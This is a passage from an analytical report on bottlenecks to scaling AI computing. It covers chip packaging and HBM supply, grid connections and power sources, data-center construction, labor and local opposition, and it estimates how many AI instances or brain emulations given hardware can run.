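TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures are outside estimates, and the later ones are plans or market talk. The first two rows are rough industry estimates. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese report. The 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

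| Year | Wafers per month | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 15,000 | – |
| End of 2025 | about 75,000 | 2.2-fold |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.7-fold |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

By these estimates, capacity grew almost ninefold in three years, far faster than DRAM output. Yet in July 2026 TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The number of modules grows more slowly than the number of wafers when designers make each module larger.

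Packaging lines are easier to add than fabs because the work is coarser. The wiring on an interposer is hundreds of times wider than the finest features on a processor, so it needs only a few layers and no EUV tools. The clean rooms can be less strict, and a company can often convert an existing building. Chen puts the lead time for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, compared with two to three years to build a fab.

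Other companies can do some of the packaging. AsiaAI.FYI reports that orders TSMC cannot handle are going to the packaging company Amkor and the chipmaker UMC. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB-T, for processors such as those that Google and Amazon design. New entrants still need months to show that their modules work reliably, but they do not have to match TSMC's most advanced fabs. Packaging could limit the supply of AI chips for a year or two at a time. A shortage of memory fabs can last longer, and extra packaging lines do not relieve it.

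### Which minds a memory shortage limits first

One gigawatt of Rubin modules has about 96,000 terabytes of HBM. The number of minds that fit in it depends almost entirely on how much private memory each needs. The table uses the earlier figures for DeepSeek's models at 100,000 tokens of context and for emulations at the level of spiking neurons.

| Kind of mind | Memory for one more | Number that fit in 96,000 TB |
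|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, shared weights | 0.092 GB | 1 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3, shared weights | 7 GB | 14 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, own weights | 678 GB | 140,000 |
| Emulation, shared wiring | 1,250 TB | 77 |
| Emulation, nothing shared | 8,000 TB | 12 |

If a shortage forced chip designers to put half as much HBM beside each processor, the number of DeepSeek-V3 instances and emulations running would fall by half, but the number of V4.1-Flash instances would not fall. In a large pool of H100s, every dozen chips have enough memory for about 10,900 instances of V4.1-Flash, but enough computing power to run only 2,250 at 50 tokens per second. Half the memory would still hold 5,400.

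If AI computing capacity keeps growing faster than the supply of HBM, the number of V4.1-Flash instances could grow faster than the number of emulations. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and its HBM only 1.5-fold, there could be almost 16 times as many V4.1-Flash instances after three years, with just enough memory to hold them. The number of emulations could grow only 3.4-fold in that time, unless each came to need less memory.

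Emulations could run on ordinary DRAM, which stores at least three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, but they would run slowly. A simulation that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives has to read its whole memory roughly ten times per simulated second. An H100 can read all of its HBM about forty times a second. A 64 GB DDR5 module, at the 50 to 100 gigabytes per second that Naji gives, can read its contents only about once a second. The same wafers would then hold three times as many emulations, but each would run at about a tenth of human speed, and together they would do less than a third as much thinking as the HBM version could in the same time.

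## Electricity supply and grid connections

A country can run short of electricity for AI processors in three ways, which people often confuse when they discuss AI.

Power plants have to generate enough energy over the year. One gigawatt of data-center capacity running continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Enough plants also have to be able to run at the same time in the hour of highest demand, usually on a very hot or very cold day. Each site also needs a connection, meaning lines and transformers with room for its load. A region can meet one of these requirements but not another. For example, solar panels generate a lot of energy over a year but none on a winter evening, and a new gas plant cannot supply a data center if the lines between them are full.

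Total yearly electricity supply is the least pressing of the three power constraints. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world demand will grow 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,000 TWh on a total of nearly 30,000 TWh. The agency expects data centers to add around 90 TWh a year until 2030, less than a tenth of that growth.

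Peak demand is harder to meet where data centers cluster. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, forecast in 2025 that its peak would rise by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030. Data centers account for 30 of those gigawatts, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states.

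### How much power AI uses

Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Most of that went to computing other than AI. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity that year, which comes to roughly 16 gigawatts on average.

By mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state at its peak, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Much of this is in the United States, where AI uses a few percent of the electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. If AI's share is 3% of about 4,200 TWh a year, American AI averages 14 gigawatts.

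Forecasts of how much electricity data centers will use in 2030 differ widely. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity, with AI taking around half. That is an average of 54 gigawatts for AI worldwide. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centers alone could need 100 gigawatts if the current trend continues. An earlier estimate in Modern Power Systems was a little over 50 gigawatts. Data centers do not run at full power all the time, so an average of 54 gigawatts might take 80 gigawatts of capacity, which is still well below Ostrovsky's figure for America alone. Unlike Ostrovsky, the IEA assumes that shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections will slow the trend.

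### How a data center gets connected

FERC proposes to call a new customer a "large load" if it needs at least 50 megawatts and connects to high-voltage lines. Connecting one takes roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the local utility for service at a site, stating how much power it needs and when. The utility usually requests transmission service from the grid operator on the developer's behalf.
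2. The request joins a queue. PJM puts requests for transmission service in the same queue as new power plants.
3. Engineers simulate the grid with the new load and look for overloaded lines, low voltage and instability after a fault. PJM's studies have up to three phases. If another applicant drops out, engineers may have to repeat some of the work.
4. If the grid cannot carry the load, its owners build network upgrades, such as new lines and substations. A long line can need permission from many landowners and several authorities.
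5. The utility and the developer order transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the data center can use, and switchgear, which cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong.
6. Crews test the equipment and energize the connection. The data center then draws more power as workers install its servers.

Some of these steps can overlap. A developer can order transformers before the studies finish, at the risk of not needing them. This is often worthwhile because transformers take two to three years to arrive, according to the IEA's full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Spencer and Singh put the whole wait for a connection at up to five to ten years in many places.

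Speculative requests lengthen the queue because a developer can apply at several sites and build at only one. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large load. AI data centers cost $40–50 billion per gigawatt, so these charges can hardly deter a serious developer from applying at more than one site.

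In PJM, the first cycle of generation studies under its new rules takes about two years, from April 2026 to April 2028, and the upgrades come afterwards. PJM (2025) counted about 42.5 gigawatts of generation that already had signed agreements, but new plants were still not opening fast enough a year later, so slow studies explain only part of the shortage.

Other regions ration connections differently. Ireland's grid operator announced in 2022 that it would not consider new data centers around Dublin until 2028. In late 2025 the Irish regulator made connections possible for data centers that provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand. In Texas, where most of the grid is outside FERC's control, a 2025 state law requires new customers with loads of at least 75 megawatts to pay for connection studies and accept power cuts in an emergency.

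### US federal rules

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to standardize how large loads connect to the grid. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did not go that far. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. The orders cover applications and studies, the cost of upgrades, data centers that share a site with a power plant, customers willing to cut their demand, and plants built to serve a large load nearby.

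PJM wanted to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM (2026) proposed to study loads and power plants together in one year instead of two, require more money earlier to discourage speculation, and offer interim service while crews build upgrades. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's combined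 queue would slow both plants and customers. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) already has a faster option, a service that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in June. It lets large loads connect before grid upgrades are finished, for up to seven years, if they accept interruptions when the grid is short of capacity.

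### Ways around the queue

AI companies can afford expensive power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs $526 million. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year, so electricity is about 5% of the rent. A month's delay costs more than $800 million in lost rent. If paying double for a year's electricity got a company's chips running three weeks sooner, the extra rent would more than cover the added cost.

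The table compares the main options. Lead times for turbines and small reactors, and most of the figures for scale, come from the IEA. The other lead times and the costs are rough estimates.

| Source | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt of steady supply | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines on site | About 5 years for a new large turbine, months for available machines | $3,300–4,300 | 15–27 GW by 2030 |
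| Batteries | About a year | $800 for four hours | 20–25 GW in data centers by 2030 |
| Solar with storage | 1–2 years | $7,000 or more | Limited mainly by land and weather |
| Restarted reactors | 3–4 years | About $2,000 | About 2 GW in the US |
| New small reactors | First ones around 2030 | $4,000–10,000, perhaps more at first | 45 GW of agreements |
| Cutting demand at peak hours | No construction | $25 a year in lost computing | Up to 76 GW in the US |

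The quickest large projects have used gas. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. The company used gas turbines for its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

Few companies can repeat this with large new turbines. Three manufacturers make most of them, and only a few foundries can cast blades that survive the heat inside. Orders rose 70% in 2025. According to Patel, part of Google's capital spending in 2026 goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Developers who need power sooner can combine many smaller turbines or piston engines, but these usually burn more fuel for the same electricity.

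A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators, because some will be under repair and the data center's demand can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the load they serve. If turbines cost $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, they cost about $3,300–4,300 per kilowatt of load, less than a tenth of the data center's cost per kilowatt.

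The IEA tracks on-site gas projects in the United States by satellite, and only about a fifth of them have begun clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Patel puts the growth of American data centers at 20 gigawatts for 2026, so this capacity would cover roughly one year's growth.

**Solar and batteries.** Many factories make solar panels and batteries, so buyers depend less on a few suppliers. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about a quarter of their peak output. A steady gigawatt therefore takes at least four gigawatts of panels, plus about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last from afternoon to the next morning. At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this costs $7.2 billion, about a sixth of the data center's cost. Several cloudy days would empty the batteries,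 so the site would also need backup generators or a grid connection.

Even without solar panels, batteries smooth sudden swings in a data center's demand and can supply part of its power for a few hours when demand on the grid peaks.

**Nuclear power.** In 2024 the owner of a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island announced that it would spend about $1.6 billion restarting it to supply Microsoft. Restarts are cheap and relatively quick, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. The three that American owners have chosen to restart so far total little more than two gigawatts. Data-center companies' agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which would be built largely from standard factory-made parts, grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. None of these reactors will supply power before about 2030.

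**Flexible demand.** A grid built for its peak has spare capacity at most other times. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centers cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak hours, the grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new load without more power plants. A data center running at full power would have to halve its demand for about 44 hours a year. The lost computing would be worth about $25 million per gigawatt, while a power plant would cost billions.

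Data-center operators seldom offer this, because many customers expect uninterrupted service and a pause can disrupt a training run. Many sites could instead start their backup generators. On 22 July 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched to on-site generators after a minor grid fault (PJM, 2026). The switch was unplanned, and losing so much demand at once can destabilize a grid, so PJM wants data centers to stay connected through such faults. But the event shows how much on-site power data centers already have, and planned, gradual switching could relieve the grid where pollution rules allow it.

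Operators could also pause instances or move them. A language model's cache is small enough to send to another region in seconds. An emulation with 1,250 terabytes of private state would take 28 hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link, so its operator would probably slow it down or pause it in place.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting AI chips in space. Google announced in 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027, and Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts a year in orbit. Satellites in some orbits are in sunlight almost all the time, so they don't need batteries for the night. Their panels can produce about five times as much energy as the same panels in a sunny place on the ground.

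A one-gigawatt data center in orbit would need about three square kilometres of solar panels and more than a square kilometre of radiators, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. Technicians also could not easily replace failed chips.

The main objection to orbital data centers is that they need the same chips as those on the ground. Patel estimates that making chips for 100 gigawatts of data centers a year would occupy 350 EUV tools, more than chipmakers had installed by March 2026. Orbital power would add computing only if chips were idle for lack of electricity on Earth. Even free electricity would save at most about 5% of the rent, and launches would add to the cost. Patel does not expect AI chips in space to matter this decade.

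### Whether power is holding AI back

The argument that electricity supply limits the growth of digital minds rests on long lead times. A company that orders a large turbine today may get it in 2031, and one that applies for a grid connection may wait even longer. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks and the chip shortage make very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

Patel and Ostrovsky expect the United States to get enough power. Power costs little compared with chips, so AI companies can pay for whatever source is available soonest. This works for a single company, but if every company bids for the same turbines, the price rises and the number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand. The argument is still stronger for power than it would be for lithography, because a buyer who cannot get a turbine can turn to engines, solar panels, batteries or flexible demand, while a chipmaker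 has no substitute for an EUV tool.

The record of 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Patel and Ostrovsky. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, far less time than many grid connections take. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If American data centers keep adding 20 gigawatts a year, they will add 100 gigawatts from 2026 through 2030.

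There are signs of strain, though. Patel said in March that data-center delays had kept some cloud companies from delivering all the computing they had promised. The IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the average stock of AI computing about tripled from 2024 to 2025, which should have roughly doubled electricity use after efficiency gains. Chips left idle for lack of power could explain part of the gap between the IEA's figure and the expected doubling, but so could differences in method. Our World in Data notes that estimates of data-center electricity use depend heavily on assumptions about how much installed capacity is running.

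Demand forecasts have also been unreliable. PJM planned to secure 6,800 megawatts of new supply for data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, it may need only 630 megawatts, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Part of the apparent shortage may therefore have come from projects that nobody was going to build, though some developers may have given up because they could not get power.

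So far, difficulty getting power has delayed projects and made them more expensive but has not stopped rapid growth. That could change if the capacity added each year keeps rising. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually and computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold, the electricity needed for each year's new chips grows almost 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the capacity American data centers add each year would have to rise from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 100 gigawatts in 2029. Even flexible demand on the scale Ostrovsky describes would cover less than the 2029 addition.

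### How many minds a gigawatt can run

Better chips reduce the need for new power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, while its power capacity doubles every ten months, so computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

By Li's figures, the hardware needed to run each agent fell by a factor of about 1.8 in a year. If computing per watt rose as fast across all AI chips as it did at the largest sites, each gigawatt could run about 2.5 times as many agents as a year earlier.

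The next table compares a gigawatt of H100s with a gigawatt of B300s, assuming that a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips. It uses the earlier figures of five instances of Kimi K2.6 per H100 and 55 per B300, and 8,000 terabytes for each emulation at the level of spiking neurons.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per gigawatt | 714,000 | 357,000 |
| Instances of Kimi K2.6 | 3.6 million | 20 million |
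| Power per instance | 280 watts | 51 watts |
| Emulations | 7 | 12 |
| Power per emulation | 140 megawatts | 78 megawatts |

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An instance of Kimi K2.6 on a B300 draws about two and a half times as much. An emulation of this kind would draw nearly four million times as much as the brain it copies, almost entirely because it needs so many chips to hold its memory.

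A company that replaced a gigawatt of H100s with B300s could run more than five times as many instances of Kimi K2.6 on the same grid connection. The number of emulations would less than double, because B300s hold only 1.8 times as much memory per watt. If electricity became the tightest limit, new chips could keep the number of AI instances growing quickly for a while, but growth in emulations would depend much more on new power plants and grid connections.

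## Building the data centers

AI chips also need a building with enough wiring and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI servers at $38 billion: $26 billion for the servers and network, and $12 billion for the land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. A construction delay can therefore idle hardware worth about twice as much as the facility that houses it.

These costs are per gigawatt of *IT power*, the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20% to 40% to this at peak.

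### From bare land to running servers

A large site usually has several buildings, and each goes through roughly these stages:

1. The developer buys land, gets zoning approval and applies for building, water and air-quality permits. Even a site on the grid normally needs an air permit, because its backup generators burn diesel. This stage takes from a few months to several years.
2. Crews level the ground, pour foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof, which takes roughly six months to a year.
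3. Electricians and pipefitters install transformers, switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and cooling units. Work outdoors can begin while the walls go up, and most indoor work starts once the roof keeps the rain out.
4. Engineers test the power and cooling systems, using electric heaters in place of servers. They also cut the main supply to check that the backup takes over.
5. Workers bring in the racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test the whole system, often one hall at a time.

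Epoch AI assumes that a data-center building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimates that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. The whole process, starting with the land purchase, can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). On slow projects, the work before construction therefore takes longer than construction itself.

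Besides ordering equipment early, developers save time by opening each building as soon as it is ready.

### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. The first 110,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, had about 210 megawatts of server power, or 1.9 kilowatts each. A rack of 72, which is the size of a large fridge, therefore gives off about 137 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 90 household space heaters.

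Moving air or water carries heat away at the rate

P = k × Q × ΔT

where Q is the volume that flows past each second, ΔT is how much it warms up, and k is the heat that one cubic metre absorbs per degree. For air, k is about 1.2 kilojoules. If the air can warm by 15°C, the rack needs 137 / (1.2 × 15) = 7.6 cubic metres of air a second, enough to replace the air in a small bedroom every four seconds. For water, k is about 4,200 kilojoules, so 2.2 litres a second will do.

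It is hard to push enough air through a cabinet packed with electronics to cool it, and the power the fans need rises roughly with the cube of the airflow. Operators instead pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. They could keep using air by spreading the chips over more racks, but the fastest links between chips use copper cables that work only across a metre or two, so the chips would lose the speed that lets 72 of them work as one machine.

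The liquid then carries the heat outdoors. Dry coolers blow outside air over the pipes, chillers use refrigeration to cool the liquid below the outdoor temperature, and cooling towers evaporate water. This equipment takes up so much space that it is visible in satellite images.

### Counting data centers from space

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. If they know how many chips a site has, they multiply the number by the power each chip's server draws and add 14% for other computing equipment. Otherwise they estimate the site's cooling capacity from the type, size and number of its cooling units. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres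 across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Estimates of a data center's power based on its cooling equipment can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. Analysts once mistook air-cooled units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

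Epoch AI estimates that in September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By early December it covered 96 sites with an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI estimates that those 96 sites had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If the sites missing from the database use as much power per unit of computing, the world total for AI is about 33 gigawatts, with a range of 19 to 50. Most tracked sites are in the United States, and sites under 100 megawatts are hard to find.

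According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest single site in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. If the record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 3.6 gigawatts by May 2028. Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site on the list of those under construction, should reach only about 2.3 gigawatts by then. Growth may not be slowing, however, because the list leaves out sites where construction has not begun, and a fast builder could start one in early 2027 and finish by May 2028.

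### Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene

The table shows the progress of two of the largest sites from the day crews began clearing land. The dates and megawatts of IT power come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Months since land clearing | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| 8 | 239 MW (October 2025) | – |
| 13 | 490 MW (April 2026) | – |
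| 16 | 946 MW (June 2026) | 103 MW (September 2025) |
| 19 | 946 MW | 206 MW (December 2025) |
| 24 | 1,531 MW (February 2027, projected) | 412 MW (May 2026) |
| 27 | – | 618 MW (September 2026) |
| 29 | – | 824 MW (November 2026, estimated) |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The company began clearing land next to an existing building, and by September 2025 it had installed batteries and 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. By June 2026 the site had about 440,000 processors. They could run more than 20 million instances of Kimi K2.6, at the earlier rate of about 55 per B300. Their memory could hold about 14 emulations at the level of spiking neurons.

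The data center in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings of 103 megawatts each. The developer Crusoe built them, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The first servers arrived in June 2025, before the first building was finished, and that building was fully running about three months later. Later buildings took longer. The fourth had a roof by late September 2025 but probably did not start running until May 2026, at least eight months later instead of the usual five. It may have started even later, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes the third and fourth buildings as still offline in June 2026.

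### What the fastest builders did differently

In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The first part of a site can open much sooner. Colossus 1 took 122 days, partly because xAI put it in a former appliance factory. Colossus 2 also started with an existing building. Reusing a building saves most of the time needed for the shell, but few empty buildings are large enough and close to a strong power supply.

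Prefabrication also speeds up construction. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne used precast parts and factory-built modules for a data center that the cloud company Nebius would run. DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the work by satellite and estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling systems, which factory-made walls do little to speed up, took much longer than planned.

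At Abilene, thousands of people worked day and night. Cleanview reports that the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of work on the frames. Crusoe built a gas plant on site to avoid waiting for a larger grid connection.

On-site power is not always faster. Amazon began New Carlisle at about the same time as Abilene and connected it to the grid. By Cleanview's estimate, New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Abilene also went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, while a typical building on the grid costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt.

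### Electricians and equipment

In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 63% of data-center respondents named the shortage of skilled workers as their top challenge. In November 2026, electricians in Abilene were moving to sites that paid at least three times as much, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). A widely quoted figure of 349,000 workers is the number that the whole US construction industry, including data centers, needed to hire in 2026.

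High wages can quickly draw electricians from other sites, but training new ones takes four or five years. If the electricity needed for each year's new chips grows 1.8-fold a year, as estimated earlier, it will grow more than tenfold in four years (1.8^4 = 10.5). To keep up, builders would have to hire many more workers away from other construction or get far more done with each one, for example by moving wiring work into factories.

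Taking workers from other projects causes problems. A survey described in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) found that competition for skilled workers was affecting other building projects. The staffing company Kelly Services suggests recruiting from telecommunications and grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*), but utilities need many of the same people to build the grid connections that data centers are waiting for.

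Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, gives lead times of 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear and 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers. The transformer figure is in line with the International Energy Agency's. A developer that orders switchgear only when construction starts could finish the building before it has the equipment to power it.

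Missing cooling equipment can delay a data center that looks complete from the outside. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, satellite images from October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss its target of 250 megawatts by the end of the year. Core Scientific had already blamed delays on permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer servers.

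### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents object to data centers because of noise, water use, pollution and higher electricity bills. The publication Heatmap counted two US projects cancelled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

Opposition grew further in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, the research company Relae counted only cancellations and found 16, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments rejected seven of these and stopped four with zoning bans,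 and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

The $64 billion corresponds to about 1.7 gigawatts at Epoch AI's costs if it includes chips, or about 5 gigawatts if it covers only land and buildings. The larger figure is as much as Patel expected American data centers to add in an average quarter of 2026. Some developers will build elsewhere, so the lasting loss is probably smaller.

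Some state governments have moved to block large new data centers. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a ban on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which blocks large new data centers for up to a year, as ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports. The moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). By the same arithmetic, that is between 0.3 and 0.8 gigawatts, at most about 4% of what the country was expected to add that year.

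Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that moratoria barely affect real construction. Maine had less than 5 megawatts of data-center capacity planned, and four Indiana counties that passed moratoria had no data centers. Their article appeared a month before New York acted, so it does not show how much harm a ban in a larger state can do. They acknowledge that opposition can delay a well-funded project for years. Oracle expected a large site in New Mexico to open in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to have first power only in 2029, after thousands of public comments, trouble with air permits and the state's refusal to let a gas pipeline cross its land. In November, Epoch AI still projected that the whole site would be complete in 2028.

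### Announced and real capacity

Many announced data centers have made little progress beyond the announcement. The company Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site by June. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of requests for data-center grid connections in Texas as phantom demand, more than three times the state's record peak electricity demand.

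Analysts disagree about how much of the data-center capacity due in 2026 was actually being built. Sightline Climate found at least 16 gigawatts planned worldwide but only about 5 under construction, and expected 30–50% to be unfinished at the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, reply that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, but its objection to the low construction figure is strong because it can be checked against satellite images.

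Delays are common even among more serious projects. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online in the next two years. Projects also change hands. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March 2026 and Microsoft later took the space, so the capacity may still be built, though not for OpenAI.

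Anyone forecasting H therefore has to discount announcements and allow for delays. If capacity grows 1.8-fold a year and every project opens six months late, the capacity running at any date is about a quarter lower than planned (1 − 1/1.8^0.5). A constant delay does not slow the growth, as with chips waiting for a building.

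## How the limits combine and which one binds

Fabs, packaging lines, data centers and power plants work in series, because a chip needs all of them before it can run an instance. Let K₁, K₂ and so on stand for what each stage can handle, in gigawatts of AI hardware a year. The flow of new working hardware is then

F = min(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

The stage with the smallest capacity *binds*, and the others have capacity to spare. In 2025, four chip designers used nearly all of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. Another logic fab would therefore have added no AI chips that year.

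A slow-growing stage does not limit growth until demand has used up its spare capacity. A Stanford course page concludes that computing capacity can grow only 15% a year because energy, the slowest-growing stage in the chain, grows at that rate. But sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, which was possible because AI started with a tiny share of the electricity supply.

### A surge in orders

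Suppose AI companies order 10 gigawatts of hardware in year 0, double their orders every year until year 4, and then hold them at 160 gigawatts. A data center takes one year to build and a fab takes three, so builders can match the level of orders from one year earlier, and chipmakers can match the level from three years earlier. Builders start with no spare capacity, but chipmakers can supply up to 40 gigawatts without a new fab by switching production lines from phone and PC chips to AI chips.

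| Year | Orders (GW) | Data-center capacity | Chip capacity | New hardware | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Nothing |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | Data centers |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | Data centers |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | Both |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 40 | Fabs |
| 5 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 | Fabs |
| 6 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 80 | Fabs |
| 7 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | Nothing |

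Data centers bind first here only because they start with no spare capacity. Fabs would bind from the first year if they could not use the production lines that had been making phone and PC chips. A shortage begins when spare capacity runs out, and its length depends on the lead time for adding more.

In year 5, three quarters of the data-center capacity is idle. Real builders would anticipate this and build less. Companies can also invest too little. CNAS points out that a company expecting to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. A brief power shortage can therefore lead to a longer chip shortage later.

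Suppliers that wait for orders also fall far behind when growth is steady. If orders grow 2.5-fold a year, a one-year delay leaves capacity at 40% of orders, and a three-year delay at 6%.

### The bottlenecks since 2023

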